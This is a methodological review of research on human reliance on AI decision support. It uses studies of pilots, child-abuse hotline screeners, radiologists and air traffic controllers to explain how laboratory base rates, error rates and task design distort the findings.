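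In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared crews of two with pilots flying alone and found that the second pilot didn't reduce the errors. This counts against the objection that pilots normally fly in pairs and a colleague would notice the mistake.

These experiments show that trained professionals *can* make both kinds of error with familiar equipment, but not how often they do so on a real flight. The failures were staged, nobody was in danger, and the pilots knew they were in a simulator. Shutting down a healthy engine also does less harm when there are no passengers. The systems were cockpit automation from the 1990s, so the error rates can't be applied to a modern AI that gives reasons for its recommendations.

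Experts can also give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked lay people and national security professionals who regularly made forecasts to revise their estimates after seeing an algorithm's advice. The professionals gave the advice less weight than the lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. If their employer had relied on the lay sample, it would have worried about over-reliance when its staff were relying on the advice too little. However, the professionals were answering an experimenter's questions, and they might take more care over a forecast that a superior will act on.

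The child abuse hotline offers evidence on how experience matters in live decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, analysed 28,736 reports handled by 76 screeners between December 2016 and December 2019, leaving out cases in which the law or agency rules gave screeners no choice. The software rated each report from 1 to 20, and the screener recommended whether to investigate.

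The researchers divided the screeners into three groups. The 11 seniors had each handled at least 300 reports before the score was introduced and 300 afterwards. The 16 juniors had started after its introduction and handled at least 300. The other 49 were classed as temporary workers, who together handled a quarter of the reports.

Juniors, the less experienced full-time staff, followed the score more closely than seniors did. With the recorded features of the case held constant, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in a junior's probability of recommending an investigation and 0.8 percentage points in a senior's. Between the lowest and highest scores, which are 19 points apart, this adds up to about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors.

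Seniors also recommended investigations more often overall, though the gap narrowed as the score rose. Based on the published estimates, a junior was about 10 percentage points less likely than a senior to recommend an investigation at a score of 1, 6 points less likely at 13 (roughly the average score), and 4 points less likely at 20.

The difference in how closely they followed the score is small and uncertain, at 0.31 percentage points per point of score. The standard error is 0.14, so values from almost zero to about 0.6 are plausible. The temporary workers' decisions also tracked the score about as loosely as the seniors' did, although most of the temporary workers had much less practice. If reliance simply fell with experience, they should have followed the score most closely.

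"Experience" here also covers two things. The seniors had spent more years in the job, and they had learned to do it without a score. If learning without a score is what matters, today's juniors won't become like the seniors as they get older. An office that has used a score for 15 years may have many veterans but nobody who remembers working without one.

The hotline study examined real workers whose decisions affected real families, which none of the experiments above did. But the researchers didn't assign cases or experience at random. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, and the records may not capture all of that complexity. A close match between decisions and scores also doesn't prove that the scores caused the decisions, because both may reflect the same history of neglect.

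Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children were being mistreated, so they could not tell whether the group that followed the score more closely made better decisions. A software fault gave some reports the wrong score for part of the period, and experience made no detectable difference to how well screeners compensated for it.

### Knowledge of AI

Some organisations hope to prevent over-reliance on AI by teaching staff about it. The largest relevant experiment in national security is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military uses of AI. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, using samples meant to represent each country's population. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an adversary. They could change their answer after seeing a recommendation, which the researchers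 attributed to either a human analyst or an AI.

The researchers also measured participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it. People with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence.

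This is a reason to doubt that reliance changes in a straight line with knowledge, and the size and spread of the sample make the pattern more credible than if it came from one group of students. But the sample represents the public, so it is weak evidence of how often intelligence officers would follow an AI. Those officers have practised identifying aircraft, work under orders and know that a mistake could kill someone. Researchers can recruit serving personnel, as a trial with military medics shows, but are unlikely to recruit 9,000.

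The curve is also weak evidence about training. Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the source of the advice, but not participants' knowledge of AI. People who know a lot about AI may also be younger, better educated or more confident with computers. A two-day course would give officers some of the knowledge without changing those other traits, so its effect on their reliance could be quite different from what the curve predicts.

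## Checking how often the system errs and the event occurs

Even when a study has the right participants, its AI is usually wrong more often than any system an employer would buy, and the cancers, frauds or collisions the AI is meant to detect are usually much more common than they would be at work. A reader should therefore look for the system's error rate, which is the share of cases where its advice is wrong, and the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of cases that contain the event of interest.

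### Why experiments raise both rates

Researchers can see over-reliance only when the advice is wrong. To estimate the share of wrong advice that people follow to within 10 percentage points, they need up to 96 observations of people receiving wrong advice. Collecting 96 takes 480 cases if the system errs in 20% of them, and 9,600 if it errs in 1%.

Missed events are even harder to collect when the event itself is rare. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, used the records of 373,058 screening mammograms, of which 2,025, or 5.4 in 1,000, came from women with breast cancer. If the rate is 6 in 1,000 and the software misses one cancer in ten, it misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. A researcher who wants 96 missed cancers then needs 160,000 mammograms, but only 1,920 if half of them show cancer.

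Researchers therefore "enrich" the set by adding cancers or errors until there are enough to count. Most of these experiments would be impossible without enrichment, but it changes how useful an alert is and whether a human check improves on the AI, and it can change how people behave.

### The same detector at two base rates

The table shows how a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would handle 1,000 cases. Sensitivity is the share of cases containing the event for which it raises an alert, and specificity is the share of the other cases for which it stays silent.

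| | Event in half of cases | Event in 6 of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the event | 500 | 6 |
| True alerts | 450 | 5.4 |
| False alerts | 50 | 99.4 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 90% | 5.2% |
| Missed events | 50 | 0.6 |
| Share of silent cases with a missed event | 10% | 0.07% |

With *p* for the base rate, the share of alerts that are true is

*sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]*

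The detector is equally good in both columns, with an overall accuracy of 90% in each. But a participant who accepts every alert in the laboratory is wrong one time in 10, while a radiologist who does the same in a screening clinic is wrong about 19 times in 20. Accuracy is also a poor way to compare systems for rare events, because at the lower base rate a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.4% accurate.

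Participants who dismiss a third of the alerts in the first column are therefore probably under-relying on a good detector, whereas radiologists who dismiss a third in the second column may be showing good judgement, depending on which third they dismiss. The second column has about 18 false alerts for each true one, so by the threshold formula for unequal costs, acting on every alert there only makes sense if a missed cancer is at least 18 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

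Missed events are also much rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, one in ten cases that the detector does not flag contains an event, so participants have good reason to search those cases themselves. In the clinic, the figure is about one in 1,500, and a radiologist could spend months searching unflagged cases without finding anything the detector missed.

Anyone with a published sensitivity and specificity can redo this calculation for their own base rate. The calculation assumes that both figures stay the same outside the study, which is doubtful if the researchers chose unusually obvious or subtle cases. It also covers only the software. People's sensitivity and specificity can change with the base rate, as the evidence below shows.

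### The same person with a better system

In the 100-case example at the start, the AI was right 80 times, and the participant followed 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Together they scored 84%, four percentage points higher than the AI alone.

Suppose the same participant uses a system that errs once in 100 cases. If their habits don't change, they accept 95% of the 99 right answers, which makes 94.05 correct decisions. They reject the one wrong answer 40% of the time, which adds 0.4 on average. Together, the participant and the AI score about 94.5%. The AI alone would have scored 99%, so the human check lowers accuracy by about four and a half points, whereas it raised accuracy by four points in the laboratory.

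This happens because the participant has far fewer errors to correct and far more right answers to spoil. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the participant corrects 0.40 × (1 − *a*) of all cases and spoils 0.05 × *a*. These amounts are equal when *a* is about 89%, so this participant improves the results of any AI less accurate than that and worsens the results of any more accurate one. To improve the results of an AI that is right 99% of the time while still correcting 40% of its errors, the participant could spoil no more than about one right answer in 250.

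When researchers report that "human and AI together beat the AI alone", they have shown this only for the level of AI accuracy they tested. The claim may well be false for the product an organisation buys, particularly if the researchers made their AI less accurate to observe more errors.

In practice the participant's habits would change. People notice that a system is nearly always right and start to accept more of its recommendations, right and wrong. Suppose that after some months our participant follows 99.5% of the right recommendations and 95% of the wrong ones.

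| | Laboratory | Operation, same habits | Operation, after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Right advice followed | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Wrong advice followed | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Human and AI together | 84% | 94.5% | 98.6% |

The adapted participant makes far fewer mistakes overall but catches only one AI error in 20, compared with eight in 20 before adapting. This result would please a manager who wants accurate decisions, but not a regulator who required a human in the process to stop rare disasters.

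People can't adjust their reliance precisely to a good system because they see too few of its errors. Someone who has seen 100 correct recommendations in a row can't tell whether the system errs once in 1,000 cases or three times in 100, since even the worse system would produce such a run about 5% of the time. In an experiment with a 20% error rate and immediate feedback, participants learn roughly how accurate the AI is within a few dozen cases, and their reliance may look well calibrated for that reason alone.

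### How people search for rare events

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity most closely in visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered picture. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes the original laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers have replicated this result many times and call it the prevalence effect.

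People miss rare targets more often partly because they stop searching sooner. Eye-tracking shows that they make fewer eye movements when targets are rare and more often fail to look directly at the target. They also require stronger evidence before they report one. Some early misses were slips by participants who had got used to pressing the "absent" key, but the effect remains when researchers remove these slips.

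Demanding stronger evidence when the event is rare is partly sensible. A shadow might appear four times as often on mammograms with cancer as on those without. If half the women have cancer, a woman with this shadow has an 80% chance of having it. If 6 in 1,000 do, her chance is about 2.4%. A radiologist who used the same cut-off for suspicion in both settings would be ignoring useful information about how common cancer is.

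Radiologists searching for tumours might behave differently from students searching for letters on a screen, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Fifty showed cancers and 50 were normal, and all had invented names and records. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case as unusual. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

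The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They also wrongly flagged more of the normal mammograms in the laboratory (27%, compared with 20% in the clinic), although chance could explain that difference. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six, so these cancers were visible to people who expected to find some.

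Evans and colleagues concluded that low prevalence may cause a substantial share of missed cancers. They acknowledge that their study can't separate this effect from the other differences between the two sessions. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment, had no patients to think about and read the whole set in one sitting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. This is a fair argument, but interruptions or fatigue could still have increased misses in the clinic. Only one radiologist read each cancer in the clinic, so the 30% miss rate there has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

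A cleaner design would have changed only the prevalence, but they explain why nobody can run it. If half the mammograms in a real clinic suddenly showed cancer, the radiologists would know something was wrong. A laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 mammograms to include 50 cancers.

Other work by David Gur and colleagues suggests that prevalence mostly affects radiologists' threshold for calling an image abnormal. In a laboratory study of chest images at five levels of prevalence, prevalence had no detectable effect on how well radiologists distinguished abnormal images from normal ones, but a reanalysis found that their confidence ratings changed. If prevalence only shifts the threshold, an experiment at 50% prevalence will misstate how many cancers radiologists miss in practice, but may still correctly identify the better of two displays. The shift in threshold also limits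 what organisations can gain by making events seem more common. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding extra targets to a simulated screening task raised detection but almost tripled false alarms.

### How people respond to rare failures

People who use decision support have to notice when the system fails, and failures can be even rarer than events. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures of the constant-reliability automation, which the researchers attributed to complacency. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures of both types of automation very efficiently. An experiment that gives people nothing else to do may therefore make human monitoring look much safer than it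 is.

Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to operational conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in the whole session. Participants with several tasks to manage were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than early. The design copies an important feature of good automation, which is that people have seen it work correctly for a long time before it fails. However, each participant provides only one observation of failure, so the design requires many participants.

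Computer-aided detection combines both kinds of rarity. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, but cancers are rare and the software leaves some unmarked. Kunar and colleagues had already found in laboratory experiments that a correct mark helped people find a cancer, but misses rose sharply when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing. Kunar also describes an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which an incorrect mark did more harm when targets were rare. Prevalence can change the effect of the advice itself, so the display that works better at 50% prevalence may not work better at 1%.

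In the 2022 study, Kunar tested whether changing the timing of the marks could reduce the damage. In each condition, university students with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of those 100, the software marked the cancer correctly on 60, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also put a false mark on 225 of the 900 normal images.

In one experiment, students either saw the marks immediately or could ask for them after looking at the image. They asked on only 34% of trials. In another, they either saw the marks immediately or always searched the image first and saw the marks afterwards. Searching first reduced misses overall and didn't increase false alarms.

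This supports showing advice after a first search. It also matters for products that show help only on request, because many users may not ask for it. But in an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, people who expected marks later covered less of the image in their first search than people who had no software, perhaps because they counted on the marks to show what they had missed. Kunar's students still missed fewer cancers by the end of the trial, so in that experiment the benefit outweighed any harm from a less thorough first search.

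The 10% prevalence was low for a laboratory but still at least ten times the rate in screening. Of the 305 marks the students saw in each condition, 60 pointed to a cancer, or about one in five. If the same software were used at a prevalence of 6 in 1,000, only about one mark in 70 would do so. Radiologists might well learn to ignore marks that are almost always wrong. Over-reliance would then be a smaller problem than it was for the students, and ignoring correct marks would be a larger one. The experiment also used copies of only four cancers, which the students saw repeatedly.

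### Reading mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. Five years earlier, *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) had reported that radiologists performed significantly better on average in the clinic, and differed less from one another there. Nine experienced radiologists read an enriched set of mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had personally read in the clinic and others that none of them had seen. The researchers compared their laboratory decisions with the recommendations originally made in the clinic.

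A hospital that used the laboratory results for planning would have overestimated how much its radiologists vary. Readers may vary more in the laboratory because they don't know how many cancers to expect, so each has to guess how suspicious a case must look before they recall the patient. In a clinic, years of feedback and shared targets for recall rates may make their thresholds more similar.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. This may explain why they performed better on average in the clinic. Real patients may also have made them more careful. We can't tell from the study how much each difference contributed.

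Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same in the laboratory and the clinic. Ten expert readers in New South Wales, Australia, each reread about 200 mammograms that they had previously reported in the clinic. All ten did this in a laboratory built to resemble the clinic, and five also did it at their usual workstation. Decisions in the test agreed moderately well with the original ones. When readers could also see the woman's earlier mammograms, the agreement score was 0.72 at the usual workstation and 0.73 in the laboratory. Without the earlier mammograms, it was 0.69. A separate group who read one set twice under identical conditions scored 0.77, which is a realistic ceiling because people don't always agree with themselves.

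These scores suggest a stronger relationship than there is, because two unrelated readings score about 0.5 on the scale that the researchers used (Kendall's *W*). A score of 0.72 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of about 0.44, and the ceiling of 0.77 corresponds to 0.54. The test therefore came fairly close to the ceiling, although the ceiling is low.

The readers also tended to find more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers might have been more reluctant to recall patients in the clinic because of national limits on recall rates, but then they should also have raised more false alarms in the test, and they didn't. The researchers could not rule out the higher prevalence, the artificial setting or the feeling of being watched as explanations.

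The choice of cases provides another explanation. The researchers wanted each set to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed, but they could not find enough missed cancers for five of the ten sets. In the complete sets, this fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%, far below what these experts normally achieve. If some of the misses were bad luck, the readers would catch a few of them on any second reading, even in the same room on an ordinary working day. This is called regression to the mean, and it can look like a laboratory effect whenever researchers choose cases based on the original decisions.

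In the largest of these comparisons, Miglioretti and colleagues examined whether radiologists who do well on a test also do well at work. They had 83 American radiologists read test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared the results with their performance in practice. At work, the radiologists caught 87% of cancers on average and correctly cleared 91% of women without cancer. On the test, judged against the decisions of an expert panel, the figures were 69% and 74%. The lower test scores don't show that the radiologists performed worse under test conditions, because the researchers had deliberately selected the test cases and the two pairs of figures were based on different standards. When both groups were judged by whether the woman had cancer, the test readers caught about as many cancers as the clinicians who had originally read the same mammograms, and raised fewer false alarms.

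Radiologists' rankings on the test sets matched their rankings in clinical practice poorly. Across all sets, the correlation between test score and clinical record was 0.15 for catching cancers and 0.14 for clearing healthy women, and neither differed reliably from zero. The match was better for sets with fewer cancers. The correlation for catching cases that needed recall was 0.46 for sets in which 15 of the 109 or 110 mammograms showed cancer and many of the cancers were hard to see, but it was close to zero for sets with 30 cancers.

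This is some of the most direct evidence that a more realistic base rate makes a test more informative. However, 15 cancers in 110 is still 25 times the clinical rate, and the researchers could not fully explain the improvement. The clinical records were also imprecise. Radiologists in the main sensitivity comparison had read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer in three years, and some had read only ten. For a radiologist who had read ten, each missed cancer lowered measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. Such noise would weaken the correlation even if the test measured skill perfectly. The radiologists also viewed digitised films on ordinary computers, which may have obscured differences in skill.

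These studies don't support a rule for converting laboratory scores into clinical ones. Whether laboratory scores are higher or lower than clinical ones depends on prevalence, which cases the researchers chose, and what information the readers had. A hospital therefore can't predict how many cancers its radiologists will miss with a new tool by subtracting a standard amount from a reader study's result.

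### False alerts in air traffic control

When events are rare, most warning systems produce many false alerts, because their designers would rather warn too often than miss a collision. Researchers expected this to cause a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alerts respond late to a true one or ignore it.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while a small display showed nearby aircraft. An imperfect alert warned them of aircraft on course to pass too close. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and roughly half were real conflicts. When the researchers changed the alert to give more false alarms and miss fewer conflicts, the pilots complied with it less. But they also did better at the joystick task and judged conflicts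 more accurately, so the extra false alarms brought some benefit even in the laboratory.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in real work. They examined radar records for 497 alerts at five American air traffic control facilities. Each alert warned a controller that two aircraft might come too close. The researchers recorded whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response and how quickly, and whether the two aircraft ended up too close to each other.

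Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not get too close to each other more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

This early action probably best explains the missing effect. The controllers were watching the traffic themselves and used the alert as a backup, so they learned little from a false alert. The student pilots were watching a joystick task and relied more on the alert to know when to look. False alerts may also do less harm when people can see why they happened. A controller can understand a warning about two aircraft that came close but stayed legally separated, but not one caused by a random error.

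About 22% and 28% of the standard two-level alerts were false in the two laboratory experiments, compared with 47% of the controllers' alerts, so the difference doesn't come from a milder false-alarm problem in the field. The second laboratory experiment also has a figure of 47%, but that is the share of *safe aircraft* that set off an alert. Papers use "false alarm rate" for both quantities, which can differ greatly when the base rate is low. The detector in the earlier table alerted on 10% of cases without the event, but 95% of its alerts were false.

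The share of alerts counted as false depends on who counts them and how. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in the same kind of facility were unnecessary, based on how long the alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. An earlier report by the same researchers, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), found that most safety alerts received no response at all. Many of those alerts were very brief, and a controller who has already turned an aircraft has nothing left to do, so the lack of response alone is not strong evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

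The field study also has limits. Nobody assigned false alerts to facilities at random, and five facilities provide only four independent comparisons. A busy facility might have more false alerts but also more experienced controllers, whose skill could hide a cry-wolf effect. Even if controllers don't ignore more alerts when half are false, they might still stop paying attention when nearly all are. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control centre over 11 months and judged 313 of them false.

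## Checking the task and the information available

Researchers can recruit real radiologists and show them a realistic mix of cases, yet still give them a task that differs from their job. It helps to write down, for both the experiment and the job, what people have to do, what information they can see, and how it is decided which answers are right.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

In some experiments on AI explanations, participants look at a case and an explanation and guess what the AI's output will be, instead of making a decision themselves. This is a proxy task, which stands in for the decision the system should support. The idea is that people who can predict an AI understand it, and that people who understand it will use it well.

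In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to decisions. They used 24 pictures of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was wrong on six of the 24. For half the plates, the AI's explanation was four other plates that it classed as similar, and participants had to work out what the plates had in common. For the other half, the explanation was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

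In the proxy version, 183 crowd workers saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision version, participants saw the AI's answer and explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

People who predicted the AI's output trusted and preferred the example plates, while people who made decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the decision-makers were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw the examples. A designer who followed the decision-makers' preference would therefore have picked the display with which they recognised fewer errors, and one who relied on the proxy task would have picked the better display only by luck.

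The reversal probably happened because people who have to predict an AI's output must study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skim or ignore it. In a third study, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to think aloud as they made decisions, and concluded that talking may have made them think harder than they otherwise would. Besides asking different questions, the two online versions differed in that only the proxy group knew the true fat content, which may have contributed to the reversal.

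Later studies of reliance, such as those Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ask participants for their own decisions. Experiments also continued to use decisions about food, although these are unusually simple. The fat content of a meal is a settled fact, the person and the AI judge it from the same picture, and their judgments don't affect the meal.

### What clinicians do with advice

Even participants who make their own decisions may have only two buttons, "accept" and "reject". *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes four pitfalls in studies of clinical decision support and traces them all to the assumption that the AI and the clinician are doing the same task.

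Clinicians sometimes rely on only part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. Suppose a system recommends two litres of fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure, and the doctor gives one litre and keeps the drug ready. An experiment that only lets participants accept or reject the recommendation would record this decision inaccurately either way.

**The AI's role in experiments is unrealistic.** In most experiments, the advice arrives while the clinician is still deciding, but in a hospital it may appear only after the clinician has entered an order, when it is too late to be useful.

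**The AI's task is part of a larger goal.** Researchers have concluded from several experiments that wrong AI diagnoses mislead clinicians. But on a ward, a doctor who sees an unexpected diagnosis may order a test or book an early follow-up, and the patient may benefit even though the diagnosis was wrong. An experiment that ends with the diagnosis records the mistake but can't measure that benefit.

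Clinicians have used AI explanations to talk to patients and to justify decisions to colleagues. An explanation that never changed a diagnosis would look worthless in an experiment that measured reliance, but a clinic might still want it for these purposes.

These pitfalls can bias results in either direction. Advice that arrives too late makes a system less useful in practice than in the laboratory, while follow-up tests and better conversations make it more useful. Sivaraman and colleagues' position paper draws partly on their own projects and doesn't estimate how often each pitfall occurs or how much it matters. They would keep measuring reliance where it suits the task. For radiology, they suggest asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of counting accepted diagnoses. They also warn that a result for an AI in one role, such as a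 bedside alert, may not hold for another, such as a reference manual, even when both studies use the same measures.

In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) found some of these problems in their own experiment. They built a program that classifies photographs of mouth lesions as cancer, ulcers or injuries, and wanted to compare two versions of its display. Ten dental specialists diagnosed photographs in quick succession, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's.

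In interviews, the specialists objected to the task. "We don't actually work this way," said a senior clinician, who would normally see the patient and consider their age, whether they smoked and whether they wore braces. Others said they would consult such a program only for difficult cases, not for one case after another. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that making many decisions without a break may encourage over-reliance. If so, some of the over-reliance found in published experiments comes from the format of those experiments.

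One of the two displays revealed its information in stages, which was meant to make people think before they followed the AI, but average reliance rose from 0.10 to 0.14. Reliance was measured as weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the AI's advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. With ten participants, the increase could easily be chance. The interviews are better evidence, but only of what the clinicians considered missing. We can't tell from them how much more accurate the specialists would have been if they had known who smoked. Turchi and colleagues suggest including such facts in future experiments even if the AI can't use them.

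### What the person knows and the system doesn't

A clinician may know something the AI system doesn't, such as a patient's smoking habits. This private information is one of the main reasons to leave a decision to a person, and an experiment that gives the participant and the AI the same file removes it.

Suppose a risk score rates 100 reports of child abuse as low risk, and 10 of the children are in fact in danger. Someone who follows the score closes all 100 cases and is right in 90. Now suppose a laboratory participant and a real screener each override the score in 12 cases. The participant has only the file, which we'll assume contains nothing useful beyond what the score already used, so those 12 are effectively random. The screener has also heard the phone calls and chooses the 12 cases in which the caller described a fresh injury, and eight of those children are in danger.

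| | Laboratory, file only | Hotline, file and phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 88% | 88% |
| Children in danger whom the person investigates | 1.2 | 8 |
| Needless investigations | 10.8 | 4 |
| Children in danger whom the person misses | 8.8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 80.4 | 94 |

The laboratory participant and the hotline worker disagree with the score equally often. Their disagreement lowers accuracy by almost 10 points in the laboratory but raises it by four points on the hotline. If an organisation relied on the laboratory result and stopped its staff from overriding the score, it would miss all 10 children in danger instead of two.

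Private information doesn't always help. The caller may be a parent in a custody dispute, and a vivid story can outweigh better evidence in the file. Whether overrides do more good than harm depends on how good the person's private information is, and an experiment that gives everyone the same file can't measure that.

### What counts as correct

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use a causal diagram to compare experiments with real decisions. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects, and it has five main parts:

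- *X* is the recorded information that the system uses.
- *Z* is information that only the person has.
- *D* is the decision. *X* can influence both the person and the algorithm, but *Z* influences only the person.
- *Y\** is the outcome that the decision-maker cares about, which nobody can observe directly.
- *Y* is a recorded outcome that stands in for *Y\**, and the system learns to predict it.

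In many jobs, the diagram also has arrows from *D* to *Y\** and *Y*, because the decision changes what happens next. The food experiment and the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County look very different on this diagram.

| | Food experiment | Child abuse hotline |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | A picture of a meal | Government records on the family |
| *Z* | Nothing | The phone call |
| *D* | An answer on a screen | Whether to investigate |
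| *Y\** | Fat content | Whether the child is in danger |
| *Y* | Fat content | Whether the county later removes the child from home |
| Does *D* affect the outcome? | No | Yes |

Guerdan and colleagues extended a literature review by Lai and colleagues and found 72 experiments on decisions supported by predictions. In 66 of them (92%), the design assumed that *Y* and *Y\** were the same, that the person had no private information, and that the decision didn't affect the outcome. Only two experiments, both on house prices, gave people information that the AI lacked. None of the 72 varied the effect of the decision on the outcome.

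When all three assumptions hold, everyone can agree on what "correct" means. Each of them can fail at work.

*Measurement error* is a systematic difference between *Y* and *Y\**. The first version of the Allegheny score also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county later dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. A screener who rejected such a score might have judged the child's risk correctly but still been counted as wrong because someone reported the family again.

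If the record misstates one case in ten, a person who judged every child perfectly would score only 90% against it. A system that had learned to reproduce some of the record's mistakes could score higher, and an experimenter would conclude that the person should have relied on it more. To find this problem, Guerdan and colleagues recommend imagining a system that predicts *Y* perfectly and asking what would still worry us about using it.

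A good warning can look like a false alarm when acting on it prevents the harm. Suppose 40 of 100 high-scoring children would come to harm if nobody intervened, and an investigation would protect half of those 40. The score is equally good whether or not screeners investigate, but if they investigate all 100 children, only 20 come to harm and 80 warnings look false, compared with 60 if they investigate none.

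The decision also determines which outcomes people can observe. A court can learn whether a defendant commits another crime on bail only if a judge grants bail. The same gap affects many laboratory tasks because researchers build them from old records. A typical trust experiment uses past loan applicants whose repayment history is known, and only applicants who received a loan have one. Applicants whom the bank refused can't appear in the experiment, although loan officers at work also receive advice about such people.

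*Unobserved information*, which the person has but the system lacks, gives the person an advantage. If the decision affects the outcome, this information can also distort the system's training data. For example, if past screeners investigated families because the phone calls sounded alarming, and the investigations protected the children, the records make those families look safer than they were. A system without access to the calls cannot correct for this.

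The diagram shows which differences to look for but not how large their effects are, and it doesn't discredit the 66 experiments. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that results from a task like counting jellybeans, where the number doesn't depend on anybody's answer, carry over most readily to jobs with the same structure, such as measuring forest cover from satellite images.

### The scoring fault on the hotline

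For more than a year, the Allegheny hotline displayed some wrong risk scores, so researchers could study how people respond to bad advice when they have information the tool lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed decisions from before and after the score was introduced in August 2016, up to the end of 2017.

The score, from 1 to 20, summarised hundreds of items from government records. A fault made some live database queries return zeros, so a family with a long history of contact with child services could appear to have none. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been. Most displayed scores were correct or close, but some were much too low or too high.

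Screeners did not follow the score blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the agency went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores had been too low, and in only 15% of the others in that range.

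Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake because of the fault.

They still looked at the score. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct removal score was high enough for a flag, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

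De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important factor was probably the information that screeners had besides the score. They knew what the caller had said, which was never included in the score. They could also open the county's records, where the family history was still correct even when the score had been calculated as if it were zero. Many had learned to read those records before the score existed, and Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer staff followed the score more closely. Participants in a laboratory version of the task that showed only the score would have had no way to correct it.

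Screeners may not have noticed the errors. They would have produced the same figures if they had read the file, decided the family was at risk and given the score little weight.

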